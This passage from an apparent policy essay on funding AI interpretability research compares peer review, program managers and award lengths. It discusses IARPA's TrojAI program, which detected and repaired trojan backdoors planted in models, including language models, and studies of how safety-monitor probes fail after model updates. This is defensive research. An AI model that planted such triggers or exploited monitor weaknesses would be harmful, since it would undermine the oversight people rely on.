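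Evidence from venture capital hints at how frequent reviews might affect a field with both kinds of question. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors began to make more small bets and to abandon them more readily, an approach known as "spray and pray". Relatively more money then went to products whose prospects became clear quickly and cheaply, and relatively less to complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. If interpretability funding shifted similarly, pragmatic projects would gain at the expense of ambitious ones, without anyone deciding that pragmatic work mattered more.

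Funders could respond by spacing reviews differently. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, a blog post on research funding, suggests that a string of shorter grants with milestones could support long projects, with the first milestone perhaps one, two or three years after the start, depending on the field. Reviews every six months would give a team building a flaw detector time for many attempts, but they would mostly reward a team trying to explain how a network computes for staying close to methods that already produce results.

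The agency also has to decide what counts as passing. If a team can pass by slightly improving an autoencoder's reconstruction score, it has little reason to try a new approach, like the lemonade seller who could earn enough without leaving the business district. A better rule might let a team pass either by showing that its new approach works or by showing clearly why it doesn't. Reviewers would then need to know the field well enough to tell an informative failure from a poor excuse.

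## Do program managers or peer reviewers choose better projects

Reviewing a project partway through matters less if the agency chose well at the start. Choosing a project involves setting a topic, such as finding hidden flaws in models, and picking which proposals on that topic to fund. A DARPA program manager does both. In an ordinary NSF competition, researchers choose their own topics and merit review guides the choice among their proposals. An agency can also split the two decisions, for example by having a manager set the topic and a panel pick the proposals. The best evidence on both decisions comes from medicine, energy and military technology.

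### What reviewers' scores predict

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for more than 130,000 medical research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH turns each panel's score into a percentile, where lower is better, and funds proposals mostly in that order until the money runs out. Famous scientists tend to score well and publish a lot, so a simple comparison might only show that reviewers recognize names. Li and Agha therefore compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, earlier grants, experience and institutions.

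Reviewers' scores still predicted results. The economist Lars Lefgren, quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, said reviewers "do on average have a clue". When a grant's score was about ten percentile points worse, its papers received 15% fewer citations. The article also reports 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents.

The mean was 291 citations per grant, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. That is small compared with the variation between grants, which had a median of 116 citations and a standard deviation of 574. An agency that funds thousands of grants gains a lot from a signal of that size, but an agency choosing ten interpretability projects might not be able to tell it from chance variation. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant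 productivity* and found that scores predicted performance only near the top of the range, not for most grants.

Li and Agha also found that the grants NIH funded despite very poor scores, about 1% of the total, did better than their scores suggested. NIH staff apparently had good reasons for these rare exceptions, though they may choose less well if they make exceptions routinely. The study covers only funded grants, so it can't show whether panels rejected better ideas than the ones they chose.

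### How far reviewers agree

If reviewers can recognize good proposals, they should tend to pick the same ones. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how much they lowered the score for a given number of weaknesses.

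The test was harder than a normal competition because there were no bad proposals for the reviewers to agree about. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had funded every application, some immediately and others after revision.

A standard measure called reliability shows why this matters. Let Q be the variance in quality between proposals, and N the variance between reviewers' scores for the same proposal. The reliability of a single review is then

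r = Q / (Q + N).

If Q is 1 and N is 3, r is 0.25. If removing the weak proposals lowers Q to 0.2, r drops to about 0.06, even though the reviewers are no more careless than before. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern in real reviews. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones.

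Reviewers disagree a lot in ordinary competitions too. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was low at all four, ranging from 0.18 to 0.29. The paper cites an early study of NSF reviews that found a range of 0.17 to 0.37.

Adding reviewers helps, but slowly. The average of k reviews has a reliability of

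kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When a single reviewer's score has a reliability (r) of 0.25, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.5, and it takes nine reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good". Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers. Specialists disagreed with each other more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Reviewers' stable habits, such as always scoring far from their colleagues, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers wouldn't help much.

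Li and Agha's result can hold even if agreement between reviewers is low, because a noisy score can still predict something across 130,000 grants. Reviewers who agree can also be wrong. In 2024, a panel of interpretability researchers might well have agreed that sparse autoencoders were the best thing to fund, and their agreement wouldn't have proved them right.

Peer review is more useful to an agency for removing weak proposals than for ranking strong ones, but when only 10% of proposals are funded, most of the difficult decisions are between strong ones.

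### Letting a director overrule the scores

ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, is unusually informative because outside experts score its proposals, but a program manager on its staff, called a program director, can ignore the scores. The program director reads the reviews and the applicants' replies, then recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's head nearly always accepts the recommendations.

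Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used ARPA-E's internal records on 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. They calculated which proposals each program would have funded if it had taken those with the highest average scores. If a program funded nine projects, for instance, the cutoff was the ninth-best score. Of 165 finished projects, 55% had scored below their program's cutoff. Ignoring the scores would have produced about 69%, so program directors gave the scores some weight, but not much.

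The directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer loved, even if another reviewer hated them. When two proposals had the same average score, the directors were more likely to choose the one that reviewers called "creative". Some also told Goldstein and Kearney that they tried to cover several technical approaches, which is hard for an outside reviewer who sees only a few proposals. A director of an interpretability program could use the same freedom to avoid funding many versions of one method.

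Directors varied widely in how often they departed from the scores. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports that the share of low-scoring projects ranged from about 30% in one program to 91% in another. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on which director ran the program, much as an NIH applicant's chances depend on the reviewers.

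The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others, at least at first:

| Early result | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| A step toward the market, such as private investment | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |

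The ranges, calculated from Goldstein and Kearney's standard errors, are so wide that the directors' choices could have been considerably better or worse than the reviewers' favorites. In one result that does go against the directors, projects that would have fallen below the funding line if proposals were ranked by their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This may be chance, since the same table has 15 comparisons.

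If the two groups did equally well, the directors may have spotted strengths that the reviewers missed, or the scores may have been nearly useless, in which case a lottery among the low-scoring proposals would have worked just as well. Goldstein and Kearney can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows what would have happened to the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. The records also end too early to include any breakthroughs, which are the main reason for taking such risks.

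ARPA-E's directors had expert reviews, and several said they paid more attention to the comments than to the scores. The study therefore shows how well managers choose projects when they have peer reviewers' advice but don't have to follow it, not how well they would choose without it.

### How often ARPA-E changed or ended projects

A program director who makes a risky choice can correct it later. The law requires ARPA-E program directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Azoulay and colleagues report that projects were far more likely to be terminated if they missed major milestones.

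Directors often changed plans, usually by giving teams more time. The finished projects in Goldstein and Kearney's sample were supposed to last 2.2 years on average and took 2.7. The projects' average budget grew by 11%, from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. The sample leaves out projects that were still running at the end of 2015, so the typical extension was probably longer.

In their earlier paper on project management, Goldstein and Kearney found that projects whose time or budget ARPA-E had cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This may mean that directors correctly identified the failing projects. But a team that learns it is losing funding may stop writing papers and start looking for other work, so the cut could have caused some of the poor results.

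More recent evidence suggests that ARPA-E's money is useful, but is less informative about whether the agency chooses good projects. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes a new National Academies review, which found that companies that won an award went on to gain more patents and funding than companies that applied and lost. The winners may have been better companies to begin with. If so, the gap reflects both good selection and the money, and comparing all winners with all losers can't separate the two.

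### Who should set the topic?

One way around this problem is to compare only the applicants closest to the funding line. Suppose an agency scores proposals out of 100 and funds everything above 70. Firms that score 69 and 71 are probably almost equally good, so the award is the main difference between them. If 15% of the firms that score 71 later attract investors, but only 8% of those that score 69, the award probably caused most of the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

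Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong used this method to study the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force described a particular technology it wanted, and firms offered to build it. In 2018 it began running open competitions alongside these, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. The economists had the evaluations of thousands of proposals, including those that lost.

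Firms that narrowly won an open competition were later more likely than firms that narrowly lost one to raise venture capital, win military contracts outside the small-business program, and get patents. Winning a conventional competition had no clear benefit on any of these measures. It did make a firm more likely to win further small-business awards, so the Air Force may have been supporting firms that had become good at applying.

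The open competitions also attracted younger firms with less experience of military work, and these firms may have had more to gain from an award. The economists found signs that openness mattered even apart from this difference.

This is strong evidence that officials can specify a topic too narrowly. An official who describes the desired product has to know what is possible, and a small company may know of something better. The same could easily happen in interpretability, where a call for "a sparse autoencoder with 20% lower reconstruction error" would exclude anyone who had found a reason to abandon autoencoders.

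But even in the open competitions, firms had to propose something useful to the Air Force, so the competitions were closer to a broad mission than to the complete freedom of a Hughes investigator. Venture capital and military contracts are also poor measures of a theory of how networks compute. NSF's open call on AI safety produced no project clearly about interpretability, so an agency that wants this research has to name the field. The Air Force study supports naming the field and leaving the rest open. AI Forge's challenges are much broader than a typical conventional topic, but a team has to fit its idea to one of them.

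### Choosing in a small field

The studies of NIH and ARPA-E cover large fields, where an agency can usually find a qualified reviewer with no stake in the decision. Even in these fields, finding one can be difficult. For its 2026 review of ARPA-E, the National Academies appointed one expert who advised a clean-energy investment firm and another who supervised people with ARPA-E funding. It disclosed both conflicts and said it could not find anyone else with the same expertise and no conflict.

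Interpretability has far fewer potential reviewers. Suppose that 300 people in the world can judge a technical proposal on the subject and a call attracts 80 proposals with three senior researchers on each. If applicants can't review, 60 people are left. If half of those are also excluded because they work for AI companies with an interest in the outcome, 30 remain. Three reviews of each proposal would require eight reviews per person, which is manageable. Nine reviews of each, the number needed for good reliability in the earlier example, would require 24 per person.

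The agency could bring in reviewers from neighboring fields, such as statistics or neuroscience. They would have fewer conflicts of interest and might score proposals more generously. The National Academies cite a randomized trial in which evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. But outsiders may not know that a method has already failed.

Some of the knowledge that helps in choosing projects is inside companies. An academic panel meeting at the end of 2024 would have had little way of knowing how disappointing Google DeepMind's practical results with sparse autoencoders were. A program manager with friends at the company might have heard, if the company allowed its staff to talk. Such contacts give managers an advantage over panels, but they also let companies quietly influence which academic projects the government funds.

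A manager can have conflicts of interest too. When an ARPA-E program director has one, the agency transfers the proposal to a different director. An agency with only one interpretability specialist would have to transfer it to someone who knows much less about the field. The best candidates for program manager would often come from AI companies and might hope to return to one. Of the 16 program directors who had left ARPA-E by the time of the National Academies' first review, five were working in industry and another four had held jobs in more than one sector since leaving.

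An agency may also struggle to hire the kind of manager it needs. Lowry reports that ARPA-E has been hiring more people who are late in their careers or come from national laboratories, and fewer whose experience is only in industry. Many of the leading interpretability researchers are young and work for companies, so an agency that followed the same trend would end up with managers who know the field mainly from its papers.

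Program managers may also leave before their projects end. A director at ARPA-E can spend up to 18 months of a three-year term designing a program, according to Azoulay and colleagues. If the projects then last three years, the director leaves about halfway through. A project that the director chose against reviewers' advice may then have no supporters left, unlike one the reviewers liked. ARPA-E uses technical contractors to smooth the transition. An agency could also require the director to write down, when choosing a project, why it deserved funding and what result would show that the choice was wrong, so that the successor has more than the reviewers' low scores to judge it by.

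Dividing the money among several managers would reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. If 30% of new managers are excellent, as one DARPA office director estimated, a program with one manager has a 70% chance of not getting an excellent one, while a program with three has a 34% chance (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). AI Forge's Governing Council also spreads the responsibility, but a council that seeks agreement could lose the main benefit of individual choice, which is that one enthusiast can fund an idea that others dislike.

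### A comparison that would settle more

No study compares program managers with peer reviewers on interpretability projects, or milestone-driven with investigator-initiated funding in this field. An agency could run a useful comparison of the two ways of choosing as follows:

1. Publish one call for interpretability proposals, open to any question in the field.
2. Have a peer panel rank all the proposals, and have several program managers rank them separately without seeing the panel's scores.
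3. Fund the proposals that both sides choose, those that only the panel chooses, and those that only the managers choose.
4. Draw some additional projects by lottery from the sound proposals that neither side chose.
5. Give every project the same budget, length and supervision.
6. Three years later, have judges who don't know how each project was chosen assess the results.

The proposals that only one side chooses matter most, because comparing their results shows directly whose judgment was better. ARPA-E's records don't allow this comparison, since the agency never funded proposals that reviewers favored but its directors turned down. The lottery would show whether either side chose better than chance. Equal supervision is necessary because managers might otherwise give extra help to projects they chose.

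The experiment would need about 64 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If program managers and reviewers agreed on half of their choices, as roughly happened at ARPA-E, there would be 64 projects that both chose, 64 that only program managers chose, 64 that only reviewers chose, and 64 from the lottery. At $100,000 each, these 256 projects would cost $25.6 million, less than 4% of what NSF says it invests in AI in one year. Grants of that size would suit small studies better than work on the largest models, and the best way to choose projects might be different for that work.

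Finding enough good proposals could be harder than finding the money. The UK's Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications, but it covered a much broader subject. An experiment on interpretability funding might therefore have to pool proposals from several funding calls or countries. The judges would need to assess results without favoring one research goal. They could test flaw detectors on hidden flaws, test whether explanations make correct predictions, and check which methods other groups were still using.

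A second comparison could test whether the agency or researchers should choose the topic. The agency would randomly divide interested universities into two groups, inviting one to propose projects on a list of specific problems and the other to propose any interpretability project. It would use the same panel and budget for both.

AI Forge could start more cheaply by keeping each council member's first ranking of the proposals, made before the members discuss them, and by tracking both the winners and the teams that just missed an award. With only a few awards a year, it would take many cycles to learn much, but the records would cost almost nothing to keep.

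## How long an award should last when models change every year

An agency can choose an excellent project and still pay for results about a model that hardly anyone uses by the time they appear. A team names its target model in a proposal, waits for the award and does the research, and developers keep releasing new models all the while. If L is the award lag, D is the duration of the work and R is the time between releases, the number of model generations that pass is

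G = (L + D) / R.

The table works this out for several American schemes, with the lag and the work in months.

| Award | Lag | Work | Generations, one release a year | Generations, one release every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's Explainable AI program | 9 | 48 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| Three-year NSF grant | 6 | 36 | 3.5 | 7 |
| CLARA award | 4 | 24 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| AI Forge project | 6 | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
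| NSF AI institute | 24 | 60 | 7 | 14 |

Two of these lags make the agencies look faster than they are. NSF's lag is about ten months when counted from the call for proposals, which raises the yearly figure for a grant to 3.8. AI Forge still listed no winners almost six months after its launch.

One release a year is also slow by recent standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Many releases are small updates, so a new one doesn't necessarily make a project obsolete. But four years can be long enough for the whole field to change. DARPA wrote the call for its Explainable AI program in 2016, the year before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

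The formula assumes that a team can't change its target. If it can, what matters is the time since it last chose a model. A four-year project that picks a new model every 12 months always works on one it chose within the past year. If work starts six months after the proposal, a one-year project that names its model in the proposal finishes 18 months after choosing it. So a long award can produce more current results than a short one if it allows the model to change.

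### TrojAI's successive tests

IARPA tried this approach in TrojAI, a program to detect trojans. A trojan is a hidden behavior, planted in a model, that only a particular trigger sets off. For example, a model that recognizes road signs might misread a stop sign only when it has a yellow sticky note on it. IARPA wanted software that could examine a finished model and estimate the chance that it contained a trojan, without seeing the training data or knowing the trigger.

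The draft call for TrojAI covered only models that classify images and set out about 24 months of work, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018). The U.S. Army Research Office published the final call, *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), on May 2, 2019. It kept the two-year length but allowed for audio, text and more complex tasks later on. The second year was optional and depended on satisfactory performance. The Army planned to select proposals by September 1, 122 days after the call. Work began in 2020, at least eight months after the call.

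The goal of every stage was to close half the gap between guessing and a perfect score, and the next stage could start once the teams reached it. Almost everything else could change between stages, including the kind of model, the share of models with trojans, and the number of examples that teams could study beforehand. The call sketched six possible stages, but IARPA left the details open until it could see what the teams could do. The teams weren't supposed to compete, and the U.S. Army Research Office told them to share their code and talk every week. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, lists four lead organizations: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International.

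Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, describe how far the tests moved from the original plan. These are some of the rounds:

| What the teams had to examine or repair | Date of the round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 |
| Models that judge the sentiment of a text | March 2021 |
| Models that answer questions about a text | September 2021 |
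| Models that find objects in images | July 2022 |
| Models that detect malicious PDF files | December 2022 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | July 2023 |
| Large language models | April 2024 |
| Image classifiers, to repair | June 2024 |
| Large language models, to repair | October 2024 |

In 2022, IARPA extended TrojAI and added model repair to the program, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. If TrojAI had lasted only the original two years, it would have ended around the time ChatGPT came out, without covering large language models.

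Even so, the program lagged behind the field. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, but TrojAI's teams couldn't start on large language models until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, because it was one of the first whose weights researchers could get. The language-model round in the table came 14 months later. Reese and colleagues list audio, reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than about seven billion parameters among the areas TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. They write that "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon".

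### What the changing tests revealed

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. For each round, it released some models for the teams to study and kept two other sets hidden. Teams sent in their software, and NIST ran it on one of the hidden sets and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

Many detectors fitted their own round too closely. The testers ran detectors from three rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. All three rounds were about image classifiers, yet entries that did well in their own round often did badly in the others. SRI's detectors did well in the February round but poorly on models from the two earlier ones. Entries from a team at Purdue and Rutgers worked on a wider range of models with each new round. A series of tests can therefore push a team toward more general methods, but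 this one didn't do so reliably.

Moving from images to text was harder. The general approach often carried over, but teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors worked well across different model designs but were very sensitive to details of training, such as its length. They took this as a sign that much of the effort in each round had gone into tuning for that round.

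High scores also didn't always carry over to other models. In the April 2024 round, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from those with trojans. When the testers tried them on 12 other language models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier round on question-answering models lost very little performance in a similar test. Still, an agency that had paid for a perfect score in April would have overestimated how much that score showed.

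The hidden sets did work as a check against teams learning the test set by trial and error, which was possible because teams could submit new software about every 12 hours. In the February 2021 round, detectors did about as well on the second hidden set, so the testers saw no sign of such learning.

The original scoring rule caused a different problem. It gave a detector a penalty of −ln p for each model, where p was the probability the detector assigned to the right answer. Guessing 50% every time gives an average penalty of 0.693, and the goal in an evenly split round was 0.347 or less. A detector that gets nine models out of ten right and is always 99% confident averages 0.47 and misses the goal, because its one mistake has a penalty of 4.6. If it gives the same ten answers with 90% confidence, it averages 0.33 and meets the goal. Teams learned to cap their confidence, and they spent a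 lot of time adjusting probabilities when they could have been finding trojans. IARPA eventually switched its main measure to AUROC, which doesn't penalize overconfidence.

Model size was a persistent obstacle. Some detectors that looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights were quick but worked less well as models grew. Methods that reconstructed the trigger did better on large models but needed far more computing. IARPA scored repair methods by multiplying the share of the trojan's effect that a method removed by the share of the model's normal ability that it kept. One SRI method scored 0.97 on image classifiers, while the best entry on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored about 0.52.

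The testers also tried two standard interpretability tools. They trained probes on 40 language models to recognize inputs that would set off a trojan. At their best layers, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Performance usually leveled off after the fourth layer, which suggests the signal appears early in the network. But the testers trained each probe on inputs that contained the trigger, so a user who didn't know the trigger couldn't have built one. Picking the best layer afterward also makes the scores a little higher than they would be in practice.

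Sparse autoencoders did less well. The testers trained them on two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan, and looked for features that only the trigger would activate. The active features differed between the two models about as much on harmless text as on text containing the trigger, so the testers couldn't isolate it. These results don't allow a fair comparison of the tools, because the probes had labeled examples, the autoencoders didn't, and the models were different. They are more useful to someone designing an award, because TrojAI began before interpretability researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders and its managers could still add a study of them.

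### Does a finding outlive its model?

A count of model generations is of little use without an estimate of how much of a result carries over to each new model. A detector that kept 90% of its value with each new model would still have 61% after 4.75 generations, while one that kept half would have 4%. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, how much carried over depended on both the result and the change to the model.

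Small changes to a model can be surprisingly harmful to a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then changed the models in 12 ways without retraining the probes. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most about 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes that separated harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar degraded least.

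Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a much better result from what looks like a bigger change. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to chatbots and reasoning models that developers had built from those base models. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main test the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027.

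The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos and Duan both used XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful ones that use the same words. Duan used it for the most durable of the four kinds of probe, which lost 0.05 or more in only 8% of cases. This kind of probe may be unusually durable. Some of what it detects may also be superficial, since Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding requests from another source.

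A probe can also stop being useful while its AUROC holds steady. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold so that a probe would flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in their main tests. IARPA's switch to AUROC solved the problem of overconfident detectors, but an agency that used AUROC alone would miss this rise in false alarms.

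Such damage is often easy to repair. Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless requests through the new model and choosing a new threshold. Duan ran the same unlabeled inputs through the old and new models to work out how the activations had moved. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it in one set of tests, where recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair.

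Independently trained models are a harder case because their activations are in different formats and may differ in length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, addressed this by describing each input by its distance from several hundred reference inputs. Any model can process the same references, so a probe trained on these distances can work on another model. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but some transferred poorly. Probes that predicted the correct answers to a set of general-knowledge questions scored almost as well on other models as on their own. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73, a loss of about 40% of the probes' advantage over guessing.

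Feature labels may last longer still. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four language models from different developers. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate dictionaries did. To add another model, they trained only the parts that translate its activations into and out of the dictionary, and kept the existing labels. If this works on large models, a team that spent two years labeling features wouldn't have to start again. But the four original models had only about a billion parameters each, and any wrong labels would carry over too.

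Researchers know less about circuits. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the field has no agreed principles for deciding which claims about one model should hold for others. It also reports that parts of different models developed in similar ways during training, with small differences in timing. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that a model's design predicts the layout of its circuits better than its size does. In models whose attention heads share some components, one or two heads did most of the computation on each of three tasks. In models with fully separate heads, the computation was spread over tens or hundreds of them. A circuit found in a small model may therefore be a decent guide to a large model of the same design but a poor guide to a small model of a different design.

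Other evidence suggests that work on small models can be useful. Bakker and Louizos report that probes can still work well when moved between models of very different sizes, although the probes did poorly on some models that were bad at the task itself. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that features from smaller models could help predict what larger models would do. But TrojAI's weight analysis worked on small models and then failed to scale, so an agency should require that a method be tested on a larger model.

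| Result of a project | What a change of model may do to it | Work needed to keep it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Even a routine update can ruin it | Run stored harmless inputs and reset it |
| Probe | Fine-tuning damages some probes and spares others | Realign it, or collect labels and retrain it |
| Labeled dictionary of features | It may survive, at least among small models | Train a new link to the dictionary |
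| Circuit | A new design may arrange the computation differently | Check the old circuit and perhaps find a new one |

All these studies used open models, and none followed a result through several years of a leading company's releases. They suggest that when models change, researchers more often need to update their work than abandon it. A three-year grant can pay for these updates if someone plans for them.

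### Ways to revise an award midway

The simplest way to plan for model turnover is to make short awards and renew the good ones. The agency can then look at the newest models before each decision. Many professors might accept this, since those in Myers and Tham's survey cared much more about a grant's size than its length. But if a team has to apply and wait six months each time, four one-year awards take six years. The agency can avoid the gaps by deciding on a renewal around the ninth month, but the team will have little to show by then.

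A longer award avoids the wait but needs some way to change course. Agencies have used several:

| Way to revise | Who decides | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional later period | The agency | TrojAI's second year, CLARA's second phase | The team can't count on the money |
| New tests with the same general goal | The program manager and the testers | TrojAI's rounds | Teams may tune their methods to each test |
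| New measure | The program manager | TrojAI's switch to AUROC | Old and new scores are hard to compare |
| Extension with a new aim | The agency | TrojAI's work on repair | It needs more money |
| New method under the same objective | The researcher | An ordinary NSF grant | A change of objective needs permission |

The last row means a grant's wording matters. A grant to study "how Llama 3.1 adds numbers" could tie a researcher to one model, while a grant to study "how open language models add numbers" probably wouldn't. AI Forge revises its whole list of problems every six months, but the revisions mainly help teams that haven't started.

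For a four-year project, an agency could write into the agreement that the team and the program manager will choose a new target each year from the open models then available. The team would keep one older model for comparison and get time and computing for each move. If each of the three moves takes two months, the project loses six of its 48 months, so the team should be able to skip a move when the new model differs little from the old one. A student who is halfway through explaining a circuit might also do better to finish that work on the old model.

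Experience with TrojAI suggests adding a test on a model released after the team hands over its method. If the team handed it over in June, for example, the testers would try it on an open model released in September, so nobody could have tuned the method to that model. The testers could allow small repairs, such as resetting a threshold, and record how much work they took. Frequent releases are usually a nuisance for researchers, but here they would give the agency a steady supply of new models for testing at little cost.

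Testing whether a result transfers to a new model would suit a probe better than a theory. A correct explanation of how one network adds numbers doesn't become false when another network does it differently. If the agency penalized a team for every finding that failed to transfer, it would discourage careful work on a single model. For such projects, the agency could treat the new model as a second case to explain, without setting a pass mark.

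### Shared infrastructure and access to current models

Revising an award doesn't help if the team can't get or run the new model. Shared infrastructure, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, can solve part of this problem. An award for infrastructure can safely last longer than one for research on a particular model, because the staff, software and user base remain useful after the model changes.

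But the infrastructure has to grow with the models. NIST's test machines gave each detector one chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, and later 40. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion about 140. The hardware probably helped keep TrojAI's models small. Testing also got more expensive, because NIST had to produce many models for each round. It trained 209 for the April 2024 round, and not all of them were good enough to use. If a five-year infrastructure award has a fixed hardware budget, researchers could end up with a well-run service that only supports outdated models.

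Access to models can matter more than any delay in the funding process. GPT-3 came out 32 months before LLaMA, and during that time TrojAI had little chance to work on comparable models. A faster call for proposals would not have changed that. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by much less time, but the most capable models are still closed.

An agency could bargain for access to closed models as part of a program, as Kraprayoon proposed for a consortium led by DARPA and NSF. Portable probes might make the bargain easier. Under Bakker and Louizos's method, academics could train a probe on open models, and a company could run the reference inputs through its own model and apply the probe in private. The company wouldn't have to hand over its weights or label any data, but it would have to report the results honestly, and some probes would fail unnoticed unless it also tested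 them on labeled examples. This would help much less with research that tries to explain the closed model, since those researchers need to examine and change its activations themselves.

### When AI systems run the experiments

AI agents can now do much of the routine work in an interpretability project, such as the audits in AuditBench. Moving a probe or a dictionary to a new model suits an agent because the steps are known and a score shows whether the move worked. If agents cut each move from two months to a week, changing models every year would take up three weeks of a four-year project instead of six months. This strengthens the case for long awards with changeable targets.

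Faster experiments don't strengthen the case for ever-shorter awards, because they don't shorten the award lag. A 12-month project with a six-month lag takes 18 months, a third of it waiting. If AI agents let the team finish in three months, waiting takes up two-thirds of the total. Developers can also use agents to build models faster. If the research time and the time between model releases both fall from 12 months to six, and the lag stays at six months, the number of model generations that pass before the project ends rises from 1.5 to 2. An agency would then do better to fund several quick studies with one decision than to hold a competition for each.

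Agents help less when nobody knows how to judge the answer, a problem DeepMind had with sparse autoencoders. Agents could also make overfitting worse. TrojAI's teams could submit a detector about twice a day, but an agent could try thousands of versions on the public models between submissions. Testers would need more hidden models and have to replace them more often.
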